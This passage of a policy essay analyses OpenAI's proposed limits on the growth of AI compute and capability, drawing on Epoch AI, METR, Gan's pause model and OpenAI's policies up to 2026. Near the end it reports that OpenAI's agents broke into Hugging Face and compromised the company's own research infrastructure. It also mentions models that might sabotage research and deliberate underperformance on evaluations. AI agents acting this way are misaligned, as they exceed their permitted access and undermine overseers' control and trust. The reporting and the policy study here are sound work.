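| Largest training run (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Size relative to the limit | 1 | about 11 | about 16 |

The updated growth rate makes the limit look stricter, but the interval allows the last figure to be anywhere from 8 to 27.

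Actual training runs grew more slowly than in the unrestrained columns. The largest one known to Epoch AI produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 24 times GPT-4's compute and three times what a twofold limit would have allowed by March 2026. There may have been larger runs that nobody has estimated.

The most capable models pose a bigger problem for a compute limit than the largest ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. A limit of doubling each year would have allowed 5.7 times as much by the end of that period. Most of the leading models would therefore have complied with a limit that sounds drastic, even though they were far more capable than GPT-4.

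### Chips left idle

If hardware would have let the largest run grow by a factor u each year, the overhang after t years is (u/g)ᵗ. The elevenfold and sixteenfold gaps in the table are overhangs only if the chips for those larger runs continue to become available.

Chips may not arrive that fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. With u = 2.5, three years under a limit of twofold growth a year would add an overhang of only a factor of about two.

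But a lot of hardware was already outside the leading developers' training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, for all purposes, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

A single data centre could quickly break the limit. The largest known AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieved 30% of that peak, the whole site could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations a day, nearly twice the total used to train GPT-4. By November 2026 a twofold limit would have risen to about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Colossus 2 could perform that many in a week, and 13 times as many in three months. Yearly inspections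 would be too infrequent to prevent this.

### Adding better methods

Algorithmic progress weakens the limit further. If physical compute grows by a factor of g each year and better methods multiply efficiency by a, effective compute grows by g × a. If efficiency triples each year, a twofold yearly limit on physical compute still lets effective compute grow sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years.

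The tripling comes from older work. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. More recently, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, including gains from post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem-solver). Its 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and the author admits that his answer might vary from day to day.

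The table below assumes that physical compute would grow fivefold a year without a limit. The last column shows how long developers under a twofold limit would take to match three years of unrestrained progress in effective compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute, limited | Effective compute, unrestrained | Time to make three years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× a year | 10× a year | 5.0 years |
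| 3× | 6× a year | 15× a year | 4.5 years |
| 10× | 20× a year | 50× a year | 3.9 years |
| 50× | 100× a year | 250× a year | 3.6 years |

A compute limit delays capabilities less when methods improve faster. Over three years, the limit would delay them by about 18 months on the older estimate of how fast methods improve, and by 11 months on the newer, higher estimate.

This calculation assumes that methods would improve equally fast with less compute, which is doubtful. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If many improvements work like this, a limit on compute also reduces some of the gains from better methods. The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolated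 to 10²³.

Better training data may account for even more of the gain. In distillation, for example, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A limit would do less to slow this kind of progress, because the teacher already exists.

### Whose compute, and which compute

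A limit on each company's growth would have been hardest on those that started small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If its spending had been allowed only to double each year, it would have reached about $3.5 billion. These figures include the cost of serving customers, which a limit on making new models might exclude. A limit on the industry's total would avoid freezing the companies' ranking, but someone would have to divide up the allowance, as governments do with fishing quotas.

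Negotiators can only partly control whether followers catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls about sixtyfold a year. At that rate, if a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a follower could match it a year later with less than 2 × 10²⁴. Followers can also skip many experiments, because the leaders have already shown what works, and they can train on the leaders' outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model. A compute limit that let a small company only double the size of its training runs each year would do little to keep it behind.

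Negotiators would also have to decide whether developers can save unused growth. OpenAI has historically used about a hundred times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before. If the ceiling doubles every year on a fixed schedule, a company can wait 6.6 years and then make the full hundredfold jump at once. If unused growth lapses, developers have a reason to train a model of the maximum size every year to keep their allowance. The second rule fits better with OpenAI's preference for small steps, but it could make training more frequent.

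The hardest choice is which operations to count. Until recently, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, than for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to get much more from post-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

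Even a limit that counted every operation in the final run would have barely reflected the increase in post-training. Suppose a model takes 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training. Raising post-training tenfold, to 10 units, increases the total by only about 9%. GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less total training compute, while OpenAI's spending on experiments probably went up. A limit that included experiments would have come closer to measuring the company's effort.

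Inference, the running of finished models, complicates the measure further. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model on practice problems, and developers also run large models to write training data for smaller ones. Epoch AI asks whether the compute that trained the large model should then count towards the small one too, but leaves the question open. Customers' use is easier to exclude in principle, but models can also do more by thinking for longer or working in large teams. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the same disagreement among researchers over fixed thresholds. Some would count only pre-training, while others would include post-training and use.

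### Why capability had no scale in 2023

A limit on capability avoids most of these questions because it applies to the result, however a developer achieves it. But it requires a scale for measuring capability, and no agreed scale existed in May 2023.

Researchers measured capability with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions scored from 0% to 100%. These scores are poorly suited to calculating a growth rate. A model that scores 60% cannot double its score, and moving from 90% to 95% may be easier or harder than moving from 50% to 55%. When models approach full marks, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart and move on to a harder one, so two models released a few years apart may have hardly any tests in common.

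A yearly limit needs a scale that lasts for years and has steps of equal size. If the limit is a percentage or a multiple, the scale also needs a meaningful zero. Researchers have since built two scales that meet some of these conditions. But in 2026 OpenAI was still asking governments to "develop common ways to measure this progress". That November it chose a different measure, perplexity, for its own proposals.

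### Time horizons

METR, which introduced its measure in March 2025, expresses capability as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

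$$P(h) = \frac{1}{1+(h/H)^{\beta}}$$

where P is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person h minutes, and β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. That is a measure of difficulty, and the agent itself usually works several times faster than a person.

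Minutes have a true zero, so "no more than twofold a year" makes sense on this scale. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. A twofold limit would have lengthened the doubling time to at least twelve months.

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A limit on frontier growth depends on those measurements. Making them reliable would require longer tasks, which are expensive to create because skilled people have to spend days on each one.

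Small decisions in the analysis also affect the results more as the tasks get too easy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Under a limit of doubling each year, 20% equals nearly four months of permitted growth, so such a mistake could have led a company to delay a model unnecessarily.

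The measure is also narrow. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people, instead of automatic checks, judge the work as a whole. METR does not try to test every model, and a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. An enforcement agency would need more staff than METR and guaranteed access to unreleased systems.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI took another approach and combined existing benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for it. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

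$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m-D_b)}}$$

The computer finds the values that best fit all known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared, provided that other models link their tests. The method requires no assumption about how capability depends on training compute, which is useful for a limit meant to cover progress of every kind.

The ECI has no natural zero. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and could have picked other numbers. A limit of 10% a year would therefore be meaningless, but a limit in points would work. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024, and the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since then. Models without such training had advanced by only 6 points a year.

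When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. At the same ratio, if OpenAI's "certain rate per year" had been one doubling of time horizon, it would have allowed about 5 points a year, slightly below the pace of models without reasoning training.

A limit on capability growth, unlike a compute limit, would have registered the arrival of reasoning models. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that its evidence that progress sped up comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress in other areas may have been steadier.

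The ECI also has problems as a legal standard. The estimates are fitted jointly, so a model's score can shift when Epoch AI adds results for other models. A specialised model can score low overall while being very good at one thing, such as hacking. Developers can train for particular benchmarks to make their models look better, but under a limit they would have an incentive to make a model look worse until the ceiling rose. Developers also supply many of the scores, so an authority would have to run its own tests and look for deliberate underperformance.

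### How strongly compute drives capability

If limiting compute reliably slowed capability, the choice between OpenAI's two wordings would matter less. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple model linking compute to capability, measured as time horizon. In the model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. The model also allows for research getting harder or easier as methods advance.

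Write Y for time horizon, C for training compute, E for compute spent on experiments and A for the efficiency of methods. The model consists of two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. (This β is unrelated to METR's curve.) When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, and if a given percentage increase in effective compute always produces the same percentage increase in time horizon, then

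$$\text{growth of } Y = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\times \text{growth of } (C+E)$$

where ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute, and growth is measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizon.

For OpenAI's models from 2018 to 2025, research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held, limiting all research compute to doubling each year would also have limited time horizon to doubling each year, and the February and May suggestions would have amounted to almost the same thing. A limit on final training runs alone would not have had this effect, because it would have left compute for experiments unrestricted.

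The model depends on strong assumptions, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. The most important is that compute, not labour, limits the discovery of better methods. When they added human researchers to the equations and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

They tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share methods but differ in size. Time horizon rose with training compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. The test used only 30 data points, most of the time horizons were inferred from benchmarks, and the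 trend flattened somewhat at the high end of compute.

One example uses OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows around 2028. The model then projects that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

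The assumption about labour is the one most likely to fail during a takeoff. If AI systems can find better methods with little extra compute, the feedback driving the takeoff could run on existing hardware, which the model rules out. Epoch AI says that estimates of whether such feedback would sustain itself are very uncertain and fall on both sides of the critical value. A compute limit might therefore work well for years and then fail during takeoff, the period for which OpenAI most wanted extra time.

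### Compute growth and the life of an agreement

Chips also accumulate under a limit on capability, and inspectors have less and less time to catch cheating. Gan works out how this could end the most extreme such limit, a complete pause between two countries.

Suppose two equal rivals pause, and either would gain a decisive lead by secretly making as much progress as normally takes a year at the start. In Gan's example compute doubles every six months, but with diminishing returns the capacity to do research doubles only every twelve. After d months of pause, a cheat would need

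$$W(d) = 12\log_2\left(1+2^{-d/12}\right)$$

months to gain that lead. This is 12 months at the start, 7 after one year and 3.9 after two.

The shorter the window for catching a cheater, the faster inspectors have to find violations, which costs more. Gan treats each government's decision as a gamble. With his assumed values, complying is worth 2.5 units, getting away with cheating 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country caught within the window ends up in the race, so a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from avoiding the race, so with the assumed cost of inspections, the window must be at least 6.9 months.

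In Gan's main example, where one country is six months behind the other, the window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months. Both countries could still detect cheating after that, but they would no longer think it worth the cost of monitoring. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. Matched and verified safety research would also help, because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable.

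These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs as examples. The calculation also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. If only reaching the final milestone first matters, the follower in his main example gains nothing decisive by cheating, because the leader still gets there first after the pause ends. Chip capacity has also been growing more slowly than he assumes, which would make an agreement last longer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a doubling time of nine months for new AI computing capacity.

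The mechanism is nevertheless a reason to limit compute as well as capability. A cap on training runs does not help much if companies keep buying chips, but a cap on chips would make the window shrink more slowly. A common ceiling that lets rivals draw level is fairer to newcomers, but it may be harder to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, compared with 12 months in the main example. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the two could not sustain an agreement.

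### Ease of checking and closeness to the risk

Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their thresholds in compute, largely because compute is easier to monitor than capability. The campaign group PauseAI included expected capability in its proposed threshold but acknowledged that it was hard to predict and might be hard to enforce.

Capability is closer to the risk than compute is, but it isn't the same thing. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. A general capability index is a less direct measure of risk than such tests. It could rise because models got better at mathematics, or stay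 flat while a specialised model learned to hack into power stations. Tests for particular dangers would suit a fixed threshold better than a limit on yearly growth.

Of the two quantities OpenAI proposed limiting, compute and capability, only compute could be measured well enough in 2023 to enforce a limit. Judging by the years that followed, though, a limit on final training runs would still have allowed most of the progress. A limit on all research compute would have worked much better, but it would have required inspecting experiments as well as large runs.

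An authority could also use capability measurements to adjust the compute limit. If it wanted effective compute to grow by no more than a factor T each year, it would set

$$g = \frac{T}{a}$$

and revise g as estimates of algorithmic progress changed. With a target of sixfold growth and efficiency tripling each year, training compute could double. With efficiency growing tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess, developers would have to shrink their largest runs by 40% every year. The ends of Epoch AI's range give anything from threefold growth to a cut of 88%. Companies would fight over that estimate as hard as over the limit itself, and a yearly review might be too slow. Two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler, think even fixed compute thresholds may need revising every couple of months.

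## What OpenAI said and did from mid-2023 to the end of 2025

OpenAI's published policies in these years did not include a growth limit, so it did not have to settle how to measure one. It acted mainly on the parts of its 2023 statements about testing and release. Meanwhile, its own computing power grew about fourfold a year.

### The promised detail on audits

In February 2023 Altman promised to say more about independent audits "later this year". In July OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to let outsiders test major new models before release. On 18 December OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and described it as another way of meeting those commitments.

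OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* comes closest to providing the promised detail. Independent third parties would audit the results of OpenAI's risk tests, either by repeating the tests or by checking the methods. Altman had said in February that an audit before every release was important, but OpenAI did not promise this. An internal advisory group would decide how often to hold audits, and OpenAI's leaders or board could request extra ones. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is more conditional. OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

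Outside testing was patchy at first. METR had tested GPT-4 before its release, but *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, said METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since the first half of 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its next evaluation of an OpenAI model as that of GPT-4o in August 2024, about three months after the model's release. OpenAI also worked with other testers, so the gap may have been only in METR's testing.

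By 2025, outside organisations routinely tested OpenAI's models before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that the American and British government institutes, METR and two other organisations had tested its reasoning model o3 before release. The testers received early and near-final versions, and some could switch off the usual safety restrictions. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks.

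OpenAI kept control over what the public learned from external testing. It had the final say on the text of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviews and approves assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It also offers to pay assessors regardless of their findings, though METR declines payment. Testers who need the company's approval to publish can still help improve a model, but their work does less to reassure people who distrust the company.

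Two cases came closer to an audit. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible and had outsiders review its methods. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their recommendations, recorded which ones it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), made METR more confident that its own test results were not misleading.

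Even so, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concluded that real auditing of frontier developers did not exist as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and they examined models more than companies. An auditor, as the paper uses the term, would check a developer's claims against confidential records, including records of how it trains its models and allocates its compute. That access would make it possible to verify a limit on compute growth, which a tester could not do with two weeks' access to a finished model.

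### Review before training

Altman had suggested that developers might also need independent review before they start training. OpenAI's November 2025 account of its outside testing, which goes back to GPT-4, includes no such review. It describes evaluations of early "checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved during or after training.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why this timing matters. Before a model is released, thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it might sabotage research inside the company. Testing just before release is better suited to products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars. Withdrawing a model from the public doesn't prevent theft either, because the trained model remains on the developer's computers. METR therefore urged companies to forecast what their next models would be able to do and to avoid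 building any that they couldn't handle safely.

OpenAI's own staff did some of what Altman had suggested. In its 2023 framework, the company promised to forecast risks and to test for dangerous capabilities before, during and after training. Altman had also suggested that the work be independent, which it was not.

### Risk levels and the speed of progress

OpenAI's framework of December 2023 partly answered Scott Alexander's request for trigger-action plans, because it stated in advance what OpenAI would do if its models became dangerous. It graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to medium or below, and could develop it further only if they brought the risk down to high or below. The framework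 set no maximum rate of growth, so OpenAI could increase compute or capability as fast as it liked as long as its safeguards kept the risk within these limits. OpenAI promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, but it could double compute again as soon as a model passed.

These rules also partly provide the "public standards" that Altman had wanted on stopping a training run or releasing a model. Other developers published similar policies. But each company wrote its own policy and could change it. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the framework and stopped using the low and medium levels.

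One rule in the April version looks more like a speed limit. If an AI's ability to improve itself reached the "critical" level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One sign of that level would be a model that produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its model o1 to o3 taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

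This would be an extremely loose limit. On METR's measure, the time horizon of frontier models had been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and progress five times as fast would mean nearly 400-fold growth a year. OpenAI intended the figure as a warning threshold for one company rather than a rate for the industry. Still, OpenAI had now put a number on a dangerous pace of progress, which it had not done in 2023.

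The same version allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but they govern how OpenAI would behave in a race, whereas a growth limit would have slowed the race for everyone.

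### Governments and treaty drafts

Governments acted on OpenAI's request for "insight about training runs above a certain scale". In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers in the United States to report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers that sell there to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, within two weeks of crossing that level or learning that they will.

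The European rule gives officials some of the information they would need to enforce a compute growth limit. But both governments set fixed thresholds, and neither limited how quickly a developer could exceed them.

Most draft treaties with numerical limits prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. Examples are Miotti's 2023 draft and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft.

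One practical reason is that inspectors can compare a training run with a fixed number without first establishing how large last year's biggest run was. The drafters also had a different aim from OpenAI's. A fixed ceiling suits people who think nobody should reach a certain level of capability until they know how to make it safe, whereas OpenAI expected developers to reach that level and wanted them to approach it gradually.

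The international authority that OpenAI proposed in May 2023 did not exist by the end of 2025. The American and British institutes tested models with the developers' cooperation, but could not impose the audits or deployment limits that the founders had listed. OpenAI did act on its third idea, research into making superintelligence safe. In July 2023 it set up a team for this and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company.

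### Cooperation with other developers

OpenAI had opportunities to propose a growth limit to its rivals. In July 2023 it founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which shows that direct competitors could cooperate on a sensitive subject.

The White House commitments of July 2023 include no growth limit, and OpenAI's November 2025 recommendations for the leading laboratories do not propose one. Executives may have discussed the idea privately and left no public record. But if outsiders were meant to trust a limit, the companies would eventually have had to disclose it, its rate, and which of them had accepted it.

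### The profit cap and the nonprofit

In the February statement, Altman had offered the governing nonprofit and the cap on shareholders' returns as safeguards. The cap was supposed to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound".

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors who had read drafts of the February statement, lost their seats. The nonprofit still had the legal right to override the business, but its board now seemed much less likely to do so against the wishes of staff and investors.

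In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would give up control of the company. It reversed that decision in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it completed a reorganisation that replaced investors' capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns.

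The nonprofit kept control in a new form, but OpenAI dropped the profit cap. By Altman's reasoning in 2023, removing the cap strengthened the incentive to take risks for profit. It also gave investors more to lose from any agreement that slowed the company down.

### How fast OpenAI's computing power grew

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, disclosed the company's computing capacity at the end of each year in gigawatts, a measure of the electrical power its data centres can supply. Newer chips perform more operations for the same electricity, so these figures understate the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

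| End of year | Power capacity | Growth | Estimated H100 equivalents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | – | 100,000 | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 3× | 400,000 | 4× |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | 3.2× | 1.7 million | 4.3× |

From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold and its computing power about 17-fold. If OpenAI had limited its computing power to doubling each year, it would have finished 2025 with the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, the same amount it had at the end of 2024.

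OpenAI planned to keep growing. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion programme to build 10 GW of data centres in the United States. In late October, OpenAI (2025) told the White House's science office that Stargate had reached nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, ahead of schedule. In November Altman put the company's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

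Friar called compute the scarcest resource in AI. She pointed out that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown with its compute, from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and argued that more compute would have brought in customers and money even faster. If she was right, any limit that reduced OpenAI's total compute would have cost it money.

However, Altman's suggestion in February 2023 covered only compute "used for creating new models", while total capacity includes the chips used to run models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running models for users in 2024, on top of its research spending. Capacity also measures what the chips could do at the end of the year, not how many operations they performed during the year or for what purpose.

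The two quantities can grow at very different rates. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, OpenAI's research compute would have grown roughly 2.3-fold in a year when its total computing power grew more than fourfold. OpenAI might therefore have come close to meeting a twofold limit on compute for creating models while building data centres at full speed.

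That calculation is rough because the spending figures come from press reports and projections, and the 2024 figure depends on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. But it shows why the rapid growth in OpenAI's data centres doesn't by itself prove that the company would have broken the limit it suggested. OpenAI was still acquiring chips that it could later switch from serving customers to training, which raises the overhang problem again.

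### What OpenAI asked of lawmakers in 2025

Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, two years after he recommended licences for powerful models. The hearing was about winning an AI race with China. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI. When the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked about a European-style system in which developers need government approval in advance, Altman called the idea "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a notable shift in Altman's position since 2023.

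Altman was also lukewarm about official standards. TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Pushes for More AI ‘Freedom,’ Less Regulation* reports that he said of having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set them, "I don't think we need it," though he added that it could be helpful. In 2023 he had called public standards important and urged the Senate to create an agency to hold developers to safety standards. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he also called AGI "a weakly defined term", as his critics had when he published the February statement.

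Altman could have opposed a national rule that slowed only American companies and still favoured a limit that covered every frontier developer. But by 2025 a meaningful limit would have had to include Chinese developers, and he was speaking at a hearing about how to beat them.

Six months later, OpenAI was more open to cooperation. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November, urged the leading laboratories to agree on shared safety principles and to share research, information about new risks and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". OpenAI compared such standards to building codes and suggested that laboratories could agree on how to test whether they can keep control of their AI systems. It did not specify the mechanisms for reducing race dynamics. A growth limit might be one, but OpenAI did not mention it.

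In 2025 OpenAI also wrote that safety research could inform global decisions, "like whether the whole field should slow development" as AI gets closer to being able to improve itself repeatedly. In February 2023 Altman had written that coordination to slow down at "critical junctures" would likely be important. The 2025 statement is more specific about timing but leaves open whether to slow down.

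OpenAI wanted few new rules for AI about as capable as the systems of late 2025, and opposed separate laws for it in each American state. It thought that if superintelligence came unusually fast, developers would have to work closely with several governments, because ordinary regulation might not achieve much. OpenAI considered it obvious that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to control it, but it set no such condition for building one.

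### Not yet, or no longer?

One reading of this record is that OpenAI was still waiting for the right moment for a limit. It had said only that one might be important "at some point", and nothing in its published assessments indicated that point had come. In April 2025 it reported that it had no model at the "critical" level of risk. In November it expected AI to make only very small discoveries in 2026, with more significant ones from 2028. In 2023 it had also favoured building quickly while models were weak and slowing down later, so rapid growth in compute was part of the plan. When OpenAI discussed a slowdown in 2025, it again suggested slowing down later, as AI approached the ability to improve itself.

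The other reading is that OpenAI had dropped the suggestion. An agreement among rivals would take a long time to negotiate, yet OpenAI had made no visible preparations for one and had not published a rate, a way of measuring growth or a condition for starting. Its November 2025 recommendations did not repeat the idea, although they dealt with cooperation between laboratories. By then OpenAI had also taken on data centre commitments that depended on growth. Friar wrote that the contracts were flexible and that OpenAI committed money in stages, so it could still have slowed down, but its partners and investors expected the opposite.

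The evidence fits the second reading better for the growth limit, at least as a working policy. The broader idea that developers might have to slow down together survived, though OpenAI had become less definite about it. Because OpenAI had never said what would trigger a limit, outsiders could not show that it had broken its word. It could also return to the idea, as it did in 2026, without admitting that it had ever dropped it.

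## OpenAI's 2026 proposals for shared limits, compared with 2023

By the summer of 2026, AI was doing a large and growing share of the work of improving AI, which is roughly what Altman seemed to have in mind in February 2023 when he wrote of "critical junctures". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives OpenAI's own figures. In mid-August, its research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. Running time is a poor guide to usefulness, though. The agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed over six months needed at least one human intervention.

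Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, estimates that the extra labour had already made progress about twice as fast without running into a shortage of compute. Much of the case for a compute limit assumes that researchers can't find better methods much faster without more chips, and this estimate weakens that assumption. Davidson still thinks compute could become the bottleneck later.

### Break-ins, pauses and a letter

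In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 July, after finding that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and restored it with restrictions. Reinforcement learning on its newest models stopped for two weeks. The same month, staff of OpenAI and other AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. Its 1,134 signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

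In August OpenAI moved its model GPT-6 Astra into more secure computing environments, because early evidence suggested that it might be dangerously good at hacking. The Next Web noted that the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so OpenAI's total use of compute hardly changed. A compute limit that applied only to particular models would probably have the same result, even at a company that wanted the limit to work.

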